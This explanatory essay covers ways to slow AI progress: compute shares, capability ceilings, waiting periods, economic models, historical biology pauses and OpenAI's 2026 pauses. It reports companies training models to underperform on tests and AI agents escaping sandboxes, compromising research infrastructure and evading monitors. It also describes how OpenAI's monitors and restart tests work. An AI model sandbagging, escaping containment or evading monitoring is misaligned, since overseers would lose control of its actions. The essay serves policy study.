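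A fixed share also lowers research compute only once, without changing how fast it grows. Suppose a company used to spend a third of its compute on research and training, roughly the industry average on Heffernan's figures. The minimums cut that to the equivalent of 10%, a factor of 3.3. If the company's total compute grows 0.5 OOM a year, its research compute returns to the old level after about a year and keeps growing. Fixed shares also favour large companies, since 5% of a huge stock of chips can be more than a small rival's entire supply. AI Futures Project would adjust the shares as auditors measured their effect on capability, which could correct for the growth but not for large companies' advantage.

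### A ceiling on a capability index

Regulators could also limit measured capability directly. They could use the Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, which combines results from many tests into one score. This would not require an estimate of a, because the score reflects better methods, later training and some of the gains from tools. AI Futures Project would use the index mainly to check whether the compute shares were working and to adjust them, but it also describes a rule under which companies could use only models below a certain score for AI research.

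The government or approved outside testers would run the tests, and they would need access to unreleased models. Otherwise a company could exceed the ceiling in private.

Companies normally want their models to score well on AI tests, and they may train them on questions like those in the test. With a ceiling on scores, they would want low ones, and could train a model to underperform. The project thinks examiners could usually catch this by giving the model further training on the tested tasks, and it would include some private questions that companies couldn't prepare for. A model that was mediocre at law and medicine but outstanding at AI research might also stay below a ceiling on its average score, so the project suggests focusing the index on risky abilities such as automating AI research.

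Another weakness is that a developer can calculate the FLOP in a training run before starting it, but learns the score only by testing the model. By then, the developer may already have built a model that exceeds the ceiling. Engineers can track perplexity, OpenAI's preferred measure, during training, but it misses most of the gains made after training. Any such ceiling would need a safety margin like the one Anthropic once set for its own thresholds.

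### Keeping the newest models out of research

AI Futures Project favours a limit on automated research based on a model's age instead of a score. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. They could still train and sell new models, but they could not use the newest ones to help build their successors.

A date is easier to verify than a capability score, although regulators would have to decide when a model that its developer keeps updating has finished training. Defining research is harder. Auditors would have to judge from a model's activity whether it was doing AI research or helping with it, which the project thinks they could learn with practice. The rule would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but companies might use those exemptions to get capability work done. One solution is to let new models do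 safety research only within the published share of compute. Another is to have no exemptions, which is easier to enforce but would keep the best models away from safety researchers for nine months.

In the project's model, the nine-month rule would allow faster progress than the compute shares at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. This is probably because an old model falls further behind when progress is fast. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a nine-month-old model is about 7.6 times behind the newest one. If the rate of progress, measured in orders of magnitude, then doubles, it is about 58 times behind. The rule therefore tightens as AI research speeds up, without anyone having to detect the acceleration.

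People who doubt that AI will accelerate its own development have less reason to object to this rule, since they would expect it to change little. The project lists two other benefits. The rule delays the point at which AI systems are capable enough to sabotage research or to train the next model to serve their own aims. The public would also probably get new models before companies used them for research, which would give outsiders time to find problems.

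### Anthropic's waiting period

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic adopted a much shorter wait. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, work on security, alignment and safety is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. Parekh reports that Amodei calls this and the company's other voluntary steps, including a delay to its next model, experiments rather than permanent commitments.

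In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposes that federal law require a longer wait, starting at perhaps 60 to 90 days, for frontier models with significantly greater capabilities than earlier ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The law would cover only companies at or near the frontier.

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei treats recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models, as a matter of degree. At one extreme, AI companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as filtering data and making calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other, which Amodei calls "full" recursive self-improvement, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, without any human involvement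 or understanding. He says AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to allow it. He sees a waiting period as a principled place to draw a line between these extremes.

The wait also gives people time to assess a new model before it affects the next one. Amodei argues that even a limited delay stops a model from immediately starting work on its successor (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). He describes the 14-day wait as a small first step towards a speed limit (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026).

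A wait limits how many times a year AI can go round the loop of building a better version of itself. If W is the wait in days, and D is the number of days a company needs to build the next model once the newest one can help, then

generations a year = 365 / (W + D)

| Waiting period | If building takes 180 days | If building takes 60 days | If building takes 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 6.1 | 36.5 |
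| 14 days | 1.9 | 4.9 | 15.2 |
| 60 days | 1.5 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| 90 days | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Nine months | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

While a generation takes half a year to build, a 14-day wait makes almost no difference. If AI could build its successor in ten days, the same wait would cut the number of generations by more than half, and the longer waits would cut it much more. The table assumes that only the newest model can move the work forward. In practice, researchers would keep working with older models during the wait, so the real slowdown would be smaller.

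Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks 14 days is hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations would take AI beyond Anthropic's control and that no progress happens during the waits. Even on these generous assumptions, the rule would delay the loss of control by only 6 × 14 = 84 days. By the same calculation, the wait Amodei wants in law would delay it by 360 to 540 days. Häggström objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait until competitors have to do the same. Häggström thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever others do.

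Amodei says he wants a law because voluntary commitments aren't enough: even if most companies followed good safety standards, one that didn't could put the public at risk. That explains why he wants everyone to wait, but not why Anthropic chose 14 days instead of 30 or 45. BNN Bloomberg attributes the gap between 14 days and his recommendation to pressure from investors and competitors.

Nobody outside Anthropic is known to be checking the 14-day wait. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei does not say whether anyone will record or publish which jobs use a new model, and that the company itself decides what counts as capability work and what counts as safety work. The legal version would have the same problem, since someone would have to decide which models have "significantly greater capabilities". A company might release a series of slightly better models and claim that none of them met the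 definition. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait, rather than the one released just before it.

Under Amodei's wider plan, evaluators from outside organisations such as METR could do the checking. They would work inside each company with access like an employee's, as supervisors do in some banks. Anthropic committed to this in September, and OpenAI followed. But companies want to protect their trade secrets, and Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised.

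Inspectors' access matters more here than it did for older arms agreements. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece about Amodei's September essay, points out that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them. Satellites could count the missiles that later treaties limited. Nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside, because a data centre training its successor model looks the same as one answering users' questions. A waiting period is simpler to verify than a rate, because inspectors check which model did which work on which day, but they can do so only from the company's internal records.

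## How fast should the limit rise?

There is no agreed way to choose how fast the limit should rise. The 0.2 OOMs/year target roughly matched an old trend. A planner could instead base the rate on how long it takes to test each generation of models, the pace of progress people will accept, or an economic calculation that weighs the benefits of AI against its risks. These methods require different information, and they seem to lead to different conclusions about whether the limit should rise slowly at the beginning or near the end.

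### Working from testing time

If the cap rises in steps, each step must last long enough for developers to train models at the new limit, examiners to test them, and developers to fix any problems the tests reveal. As with a conditional cap, the ramp rate is the size of the step divided by how long the step lasts.

If each fourfold step (0.6 OOM) needs nine months, the cap can rise 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8 OOM a year, or about sixfold. Feasible runs grew by 0.5 OOM a year in the earlier examples, so a cap rising at this pace would slowly clear a backlog.

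Larger steps would let a regulator raise the limit faster, but they take examiners further from any model they know. If each round needs three months of preparation whatever its size, plus ten months for every OOM of extra compute, a doubling takes six months, a fourfold step nine and a tenfold step 13. Those steps raise the limit by about 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 OOM a year. Small steps are somewhat slower, but a mistake comes to light after a doubling instead of a tenfold increase.

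Better methods also raise effective compute, which leaves less room to raise the cap. If methods improve threefold a year, effective compute rises about 2.3-fold (0.36 OOM) in nine months even under a fixed cap. If examiners can cope with a fourfold rise in effective compute over that period, the cap itself should rise only about 1.75-fold.

Nobody knows how long it would take to test models much more capable than today's, and finishing the tests would not necessarily show whether a model is safe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) uses a simple model of testing in which a system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. Two passes are then good evidence against a very dangerous system, because a system with a 10% risk is 20 times as likely to pass both tests as one with an 80% risk. Telling a 10% risk from a 20%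 risk with the same confidence takes about 25 passes in a row. Testing time therefore sets a maximum speed for raising the limit, but a planner who allows nine months a step still needs some other reason to think the next step is safe.

### Working from a target pace of capability

A government that wants to use a compute limit to slow AI progress without stopping it needs a measure of progress and a rule that links the measure to compute. One such measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. The length of a task is the time a skilled person would need to do it. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months.

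Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a rule. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that better methods come from experiments, which also need compute. If the compute for experiments grows steadily, methods end up improving at a rate proportional to that growth. The result is

growth of horizon = e × (growth of training compute + m × growth of experimental compute)

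Here e is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises 1%, and m is the percentage by which methods improve when experimental compute rises 1%. They estimate e at about 0.45, so a tenfold rise in training compute with unchanged methods makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer. For m they cite an estimate of about 0.95 at OpenAI. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate also halves the horizon's growth rate.

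This works only if e stays constant as compute grows. Whitfill and colleagues checked this by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same methods and differ mainly in compute. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line over about four OOM. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the groups, and 95% after a correction for larger models that had too little training data for their size. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence broadly consistent with their theory but not decisive, because it covers only two families and the line flattens somewhat at the top. They also inferred the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them directly.

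If the rule holds, a target is easy to convert:

permitted growth of compute = present growth of compute × (present doubling time / target doubling time)

The doubling time has shortened since the paper appeared, to roughly four months according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). If compute for research and training has been growing 0.5 OOM a year, and a government wants the horizon to double only once a year, it can permit growth of 0.5 × 4/12 = 0.17 OOM a year, or about 47%. At that pace, a horizon of 16 hours would take five years to reach about three months of full-time work, instead of 20 months. The table shows how much the permitted growth depends on the starting trend.

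| Target doubling time | Permitted growth if the horizon now doubles every 7 months | Permitted growth if it now doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 0.50 OOM a year | 0.29 OOM a year |
| 12 months | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 24 months | 0.15 | 0.08 |

These rates apply to all the compute a company uses for research, of which the final training run is only about a tenth. A cap on the size of training runs alone does much less. If it stopped runs from growing while experiments kept growing as before, the formula would leave 0.95 / 1.95, or 49%, of the horizon's growth. The doubling time would go from four months to about eight, so on these numbers no cap on runs alone could reach a target of twelve months.

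### Reasons to doubt the conversion

The shorter doubling time is a problem for the rule. If the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of research compute, compute must have started growing about 1.75 times as fast when the doubling time fell from seven months to four. Epoch AI's figures show that total AI computing capacity has grown fairly steadily since 2022, though companies may have given research a larger share. Some of the acceleration probably comes from AI systems that speed up research, as METR found at Anthropic.

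Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute limits the discovery of better methods, so in their model AIs doing research would not start a runaway improvement in software. In a version where human researchers also matter, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But OpenAI's staff has been growing only 1.6-fold a year, and the number of AIs doing research could grow much faster. If it did, a cap based on the formula would be too loose just when progress was speeding up.

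If the flattening at the top of the line means that extra compute adds less and less progress, the formula errs in the opposite direction, underestimating how much a slowdown in compute delays progress. The paper's main forecast follows OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. That slowdown delays a one-week horizon by about two years, or by seven years in the version with diminishing returns.

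An earlier, cruder estimate varied with the choice of models. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, a LessWrong post, plotted METR's time horizons against Epoch AI's compute estimates. Ten times the compute went with tasks five times as long across all the models, but only 3.2 times as long across four GPT models. The plot could not separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, and task length correlated more closely with release date than with compute. A commenter expected the old slopes to be a poor guide from 2025 onwards, because reinforcement learning on particular tasks was becoming a major part of the cost of training.

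METR said in May 2026 that its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had already reached that level. A government that used time horizons to decide how fast to raise the compute limit would first need longer tasks.

### What economists recommend

Time horizons could help a government keep to a chosen pace, but not decide what that pace should be. Economists have tried to work out the right pace by comparing what people gain from a new technology with what they might lose.

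Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to be disastrous, and nobody knows at the start whether it will. If disaster strikes, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how powerful it has become, and some sectors can't switch back. Before then, a sector should switch only if

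gain from using it now > chance of disaster now × chance of being stuck × value lost if stuck

Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so the expected damage from adoption shrinks while the gain grows. Sectors with little potential for damage adopt first, and others follow as the perceived risk falls. Under fairly weak conditions, adoption starts slowly and then accelerates.

Surprisingly, the model also implies that a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly if its potential damage is large. This is because its damage would grow faster too, and when its future benefits are enormous, a short delay sacrifices little by comparison.

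How slow the start should be depends on how soon hidden harms would appear. The odds of a disaster fall by a constant proportion each year:

odds after t years = starting odds × e^(−λt)

where 1/λ is the average number of years before a disaster shows itself, if there is going to be one. The example in Acemoglu and Lensman's 2023 working paper starts with a 20% chance of disaster and an average wait of 20 years. After ten quiet years the chance is still 13%, and after 20 it is 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old, and almost 60 if it grows 1.8 points faster. If harms took only a year on average to appear, the chance would fall from 20% to about 1% in three years. So a planner who borrows this argument for a compute ramp has to estimate λ, and for AI nobody has a good estimate.

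Charles Jones, an economist, asks how long society should accept a risk of extinction for the sake of growth. In his model, as Bostrom summarises it, AI speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly chance of killing everyone, and a planner decides how long to run it. People get richer while it runs, so each further gain in consumption matters less and survival matters more. The planner should stop once

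value of a year of life / a year's consumption = growth rate / yearly extinction risk

Suppose AI brings 10% growth a year and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people at first value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. If every doubling of consumption is worth the same to them, they should run AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster (a coefficient of risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), they should stop after only about four and a half years, with a 4% chance. If AI medicine also lengthens lives, people would accept much more risk. The model gives the total risk worth taking, but whoever sets the compute limit would still have to decide how fast to take it.

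Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. He counts only the interests of people alive now, and assumes they have about 40 years left on average but could live about 1,400 if superintelligence goes well. If the only choice were between launching now and never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of catastrophe was below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

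When delay makes a launch safer, it is usually best to wait, but not for long. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes 30% of what remains each year. Waiting the first year cuts the risk by about six percentage points, while about 2.5% of people die of other causes. The gain from waiting shrinks as the risk falls, and people who don't discount the future should launch after about three years, when the risk is near 6%. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually under ten years unless the risk starts very high and safety improves slowly.

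His main recommendation, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop a system capable of superintelligence quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. This is the best strategy for many of his settings. He expects safety work to be most productive in the first months after developers have such a system, because they can then study it directly.

The result depends heavily on leaving out future generations. Extinction would also prevent every later life, so counting those lives would favour much longer delays. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had also planned to analyse how to minimise existential risk, but left that out because of length. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

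### Slowing down late

Several people who design slowdowns agree with Bostrom that extra time is most valuable around when dangerous systems are developed. AI Futures Project therefore thinks its own fixed compute shares would gain time at the wrong stage. It argues that late in the process, moving too fast is more dangerous, and each month is more useful because capable AI systems can help with alignment and governance.

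Felipe Calero, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, describes a critical window, the range of capability just before serious danger, where preparation does the most good. In this window, alignment researchers can experiment on systems close to the ones they fear. For unemployment, the window might come when job losses are just starting and voters will support new policies. A short pause before the window only delays it, and if developers catch up rapidly afterwards, they may pass through the window faster than they would have without a pause. A gradually rising limit helps only if it is still in force when AI enters the window.

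Time in the window isn't always useful. Someone might steal or misuse the models. Researchers may also learn all they can at one level of capability and need the limit to rise before they can learn more. Calero therefore prefers an adjustable limit over a complete halt. He concedes that a halt may be better if danger arrives suddenly, if no early signs show where it begins, or if preparation would take longer than even a slow ramp allows.

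The difficulty is finding the window in advance. Suppose a planner has six years to raise effective compute by 3 OOM, and the window is 1 OOM wide. At a constant rate of 0.5 OOM a year, AI spends two years in the window wherever it is. If the planner expects the window in the last OOM, the cap could rise 1 OOM a year for two years and then 0.25 a year for four. That gives four years in the window if the planner is right and only one if the window came earlier. With a probability p of being right,

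expected years in the window = 4p + 1 × (1 − p)

This is more than two years whenever p is above one in three, the chance that a blind guess among the three positions is right. So even slight knowledge of where the danger lies makes the late slowdown worthwhile. The planner needs more confidence if later months in the window are worth less than earlier ones. For example, if the benefit grows with the square root of the time, p has to be above about 41%.

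Another objection is that safety work helps most if it starts early. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) extends the model from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* to study when a company should spend compute on safety. The company should do so early, because the knowledge gained reduces the danger at every later stage and customers lose less from each unit of compute diverted from them. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, this lowers the chance to 51%. Letting the regulator slow capability research as well lowers it by less than one further percentage point. Slowing down gives safety knowledge time to build up, but it also keeps people exposed to the current models for longer.

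These figures depend on Gan's limits on how much customers may lose and how long any capability may be delayed. They also assume that progress in safety research depends on its share of compute rather than the amount. AI Futures Project, Calero and Bostrom all expect safety research to become much more productive as AI improves, which would weaken the case for doing the work early. Researchers could test this now by measuring how much faster they find and fix faults using the newest models than using older ones.

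### Do the slow start and the late slowdown conflict?

Acemoglu and Lensman mostly address how widely people use a new technology, while AI Futures Project and Calero want to control how capable AI becomes. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the technology improves at a fixed rate that the planner can't change. A government could therefore let capability rise fairly quickly through familiar levels, slow it near automated AI R&D, and still introduce each new system cautiously in hospitals, schools and power grids. Calero would limit research compute to address catastrophic risks and tax the use of highly capable models to address job losses.

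A single compute cap can't follow both patterns, and the choice between them depends on what years without a disaster show about future models. Acemoglu and Lensman assume one possible disaster, so each year without it makes the technology as a whole look safer. If each new ability brings its own dangers, we would learn little about models that design their successors from ten safe years with models that write software. The chance of disaster would jump back up with each new ability, and the limit would again need to rise slowly at first. On that view, the economists' argument also favours a slow rise near automated AI R&D, followed by a faster one if nothing goes wrong.

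Leaving limits on capability until last may also be a mistake. AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive limits would be worthwhile once AI can fully automate programming, but its members disagree about whether to impose them now. A government that waits for the dangerous stage may change its mind, or may recognise the stage only after AI has passed it. But slowing early could use up time that would be more valuable later. The members agree on starting a moderate version now, so that regulators have practice before a strict one is needed. That practice is a good reason to set a modest limit early, even for people who want to save most of the slowdown for later.

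### Who would revise the rate?

Nobody can get the rate right in advance, so the rules need a way to change it. Calero expects a central body to make these decisions but worries that it would move too slowly to keep up with AI progress. He suggests a default schedule for the limit, which the body could override, and circuit-breakers that automatically tighten the limit when measurements cross a threshold. To detect runaway software improvement, the measurements could include how much AI raises researchers' productivity, how much of a company's compute goes to AI systems doing research, and how fast scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are growing. Companies would have to disclose these figures, since outsiders can't see most of them.

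Using the time-horizon formula to correct the cap's growth rate would be safer than using it to forecast progress. Suppose the cap on research compute rises 0.17 OOM a year, the target is for the time horizon to double once a year, and auditors find that the horizon is doubling every nine months. The regulator would multiply the rate by 9/12 and let the cap rise 0.13 OOM the next year. The auditors would not need to know why progress was faster. But if it was mostly because of AI researchers, one correction would be too small, and the regulator would have to keep cutting the rate.

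Economic theory offers some support for a limit that changes with evidence. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator and a company that learn about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting. They learn more by scaling up, but scaling up can't be undone, while waiting delays the benefits. The company gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure, and it may know things the regulator doesn't. Under the paper's rule, the regulator caps scaling at the fastest path it would choose with its own information and adjusts the cap as news arrives. No other rule guarantees society a better result in the worst case, whatever the company knows.

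A government can cap compute without prescribing how fast companies scale up below the cap or taxing those that come close to it. A company that chooses to go slower than the cap does so to keep the option of stopping if bad news comes. In one model, the company is more eager to scale up than society is, so its caution benefits society too.

A regulator may promise a slow ramp and later prefer a faster one, and companies that expect this will plan for it. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, when the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule with the best worst-case outcome that the regulator would still want to follow at every later point. The proof assumes a regulator who wants what society wants, so it doesn't cover a regulator captured by companies or a government that raises the cap for reasons unrelated to new safety evidence.

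## What happened when earlier pauses were lifted in stages?

Nobody has yet ended a pause by raising a compute cap. But biologists have twice restarted halted research in stages over a period of years, and AI companies did the same over weeks several times in 2026.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1982

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique they called recombinant DNA. They usually used E. coli, which also lives in the human gut, and some feared that a modified strain could escape and spread disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter in the journal Science asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and inserting DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause tumours, into bacteria.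 Other genetic research continued. The halt had no legal force, but by most accounts researchers observed it.

The pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could restart with safeguards matched to the estimated risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should stay on hold. As safeguards, laboratories could contain the bacteria, using anything from ordinary bench hygiene to sealed rooms, and could work with weakened bacteria that would die if they escaped.

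The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, turned this into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment, and assigned each type of experiment a combination. Copying random pieces of human DNA, for example, required either a P4 laboratory or a P3 laboratory with a bacterium more thoroughly weakened than any then available. The guidelines still prohibited six types of experiment.

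NIH then loosened the rules in steps as evidence came in. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts on infectious disease concluded that inserting foreign DNA could not turn K-12, the standard laboratory strain of E. coli, into an epidemic germ. K-12 had lived in laboratories for decades and no longer colonised the gut, and it died out within days when volunteers swallowed it. Virologists meeting at Ascot, England, in January 1978 judged that copying viral DNA in K-12 was no more dangerous than handling the virus itself. In December 1978 NIH lowered most of the containment levels and exempted some experiments.

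Researchers at NIH had also tested the feared outcome directly. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. They published the results in 1979. In January 1980, five and a half years after the letter, NIH moved most work with K-12 to the lowest containment level. In 1982 its advisory committee rejected a proposal to make the guidelines voluntary but relaxed them again.

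The evidence was good, but it covered only one strain, K-12. The Falmouth experts had mainly asked whether K-12 could start an epidemic, not whether it could harm the people working with it. Still, so many laboratories used the strain that a few studies could justify loosening the rules for thousands of experiments. AI developers have no equivalent of K-12, since they replace each model with a stronger one within months.

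Competition, like the evidence, created pressure to relax the rules. In 1977 and 1978 several teams were racing to make bacteria produce human insulin. A group at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier before NIH had certified it, and destroyed the results when it realised this broke the rules. Walter Gilbert's team from Harvard flew to a military laboratory at Porton Down in England because it could not find a P4 laboratory at home. Genentech won the race in 1978 with chemically made DNA, which was not subject to the strictest requirements for human genes. The guidelines bound only researchers with federal grants, and companies followed them by choice.

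Scientists in both the United States and Britain pointed to looser rules abroad when they asked for their own to be relaxed. The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* that such pressure, above all from industry, did more to loosen the rules than the evidence did. The effects of pressure and evidence are hard to separate because both favoured the same changes. Nothing in the next decades showed that loosening the rules was a mistake. That supports the decision more than the procedure, because regulators would have been under the same pressure if the experiments had turned out badly.

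### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2025

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily, usually to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air. It asked researchers who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily. Studies of natural strains continued. The pause affected 21 projects at first, and NIH exempted ten of them over the next three years.

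One condition that NIH set during the pause closely resembles a safety limit on AI training. In 2016 it let EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that funded work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, continue modifying bat coronaviruses. If a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original, EcoHealth had to stop and tell NIH at once. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. The threshold was clear and easy to measure, but NIH relied on EcoHealth to report crossing it.

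The government's advisory board on biosecurity commissioned a study of risks and benefits, and in 2016 the board concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research was dangerous enough to need extra oversight. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services ended the pause and began reviewing projects of that kind one at a time. Reviewers asked, among other things, whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. The board's work had identified which experiments needed a closer look, but unlike the K-12 studies, it had not found the experiments to be safer than people feared.

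The department had reviewed only three projects by 2022. It approved two of them, both on influenza, in 2018, and the public learned about this from the press the following year. The Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, found in 2023 that the rules didn't explain when a researcher could "reasonably" anticipate a more dangerous virus. Funding agencies and researchers had to interpret this themselves, so an experiment could avoid review if they didn't expect it to produce such a virus.

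The White House issued broader rules in 2024, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an order suspending federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until his science office replaced the rules, which it was to do within 120 days. By July, NIH had suspended dozens of projects. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement, so researchers were again waiting for restart conditions, eleven years after the first pause.

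### OpenAI restores access to a long-running model

Most of the AI pauses of 2026 followed cases in which AI agents got past the restrictions on their test or training environments and took unauthorised actions on outside systems. These pauses show in more detail what a company does before it starts again.

In the earliest pause, OpenAI withdrew a model built to work alone for long periods from the staff who had access, because it had behaved in ways the company's tests hadn't caught. OpenAI kept training the model in order to fix it. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions. It also built a monitor that reads a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. The monitor can pause the model and alert the user, who then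 decides whether it may continue.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the sessions in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged that the ones they missed were all minor. One of these was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine, and it failed only because it timed out. No outsider checked the result, and OpenAI acknowledges that the replay was a weak test because the model would not necessarily try the same thing twice.

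OpenAI published this account on 20 July and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since access had returned. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on the same day OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training workloads, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The new safeguards covered only staff use of one model, and other work continued without them.

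### The August restart

OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed workloads one by one to decide which could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, says that its largest planned run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and gather evidence about the model's behaviour. Some research continued throughout, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also describes the halt as covering only some aspects of training.

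Workloads that ran model-written code needed stronger isolation before they could restart, and riskier ones had to be cut off from the internet. The strictest rules applied to Astra, the model that OpenAI thought might be capable of serious cyberattacks. Safety research moved to the new system first, and many Astra workloads were still waiting to move in mid-August.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which models as capable as its earlier Sol model used tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the staff responsible, who are expected to stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors.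 A regulator could adopt the 30-minute rule almost unchanged, because it makes stopping the default when staff are unsure.

OpenAI decided for itself when each workload was ready and said it intended to involve outside organisations as its approach developed. It restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

### The September halt and October restart

OpenAI had designed its new network controls so that a single compromised workload would not be enough to reach the internet. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in them and got out. According to the company's incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that this couldn't happen. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with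 tools. It did not pause work on less capable models.

News reports date these events differently. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* puts the escape on 2 September, and Arab News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* puts the decision to halt on 25 September. In an October statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says it paused on 20 September and resumed on 1 October. The 25 September date may refer to the wider halt, which the incident report describes as a later decision. If so, most of the paused work stopped for less than a week.

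The company would resume only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and run further attacks on its own defences. It also abandoned the model that had escaped, although the training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

To test the second condition, OpenAI had teams of agents, running its best hacking models, look for ways to escape. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's findings that the agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then fixed the flaws they had exploited. The company considered the test passed because the agents found no route that they could "trivially exploit while concealing" it from the monitors. That is a much lower standard than finding no route at all, and it depends on the monitors working.

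OpenAI restarted with tighter limits than before. Its frontier models now train on a stored copy of the web, without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that this restriction will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but that OpenAI hasn't described those safeguards. NIH's guidelines were more specific, since a biologist could look up the containment level for an experiment and see what a safer strain of bacteria would change.

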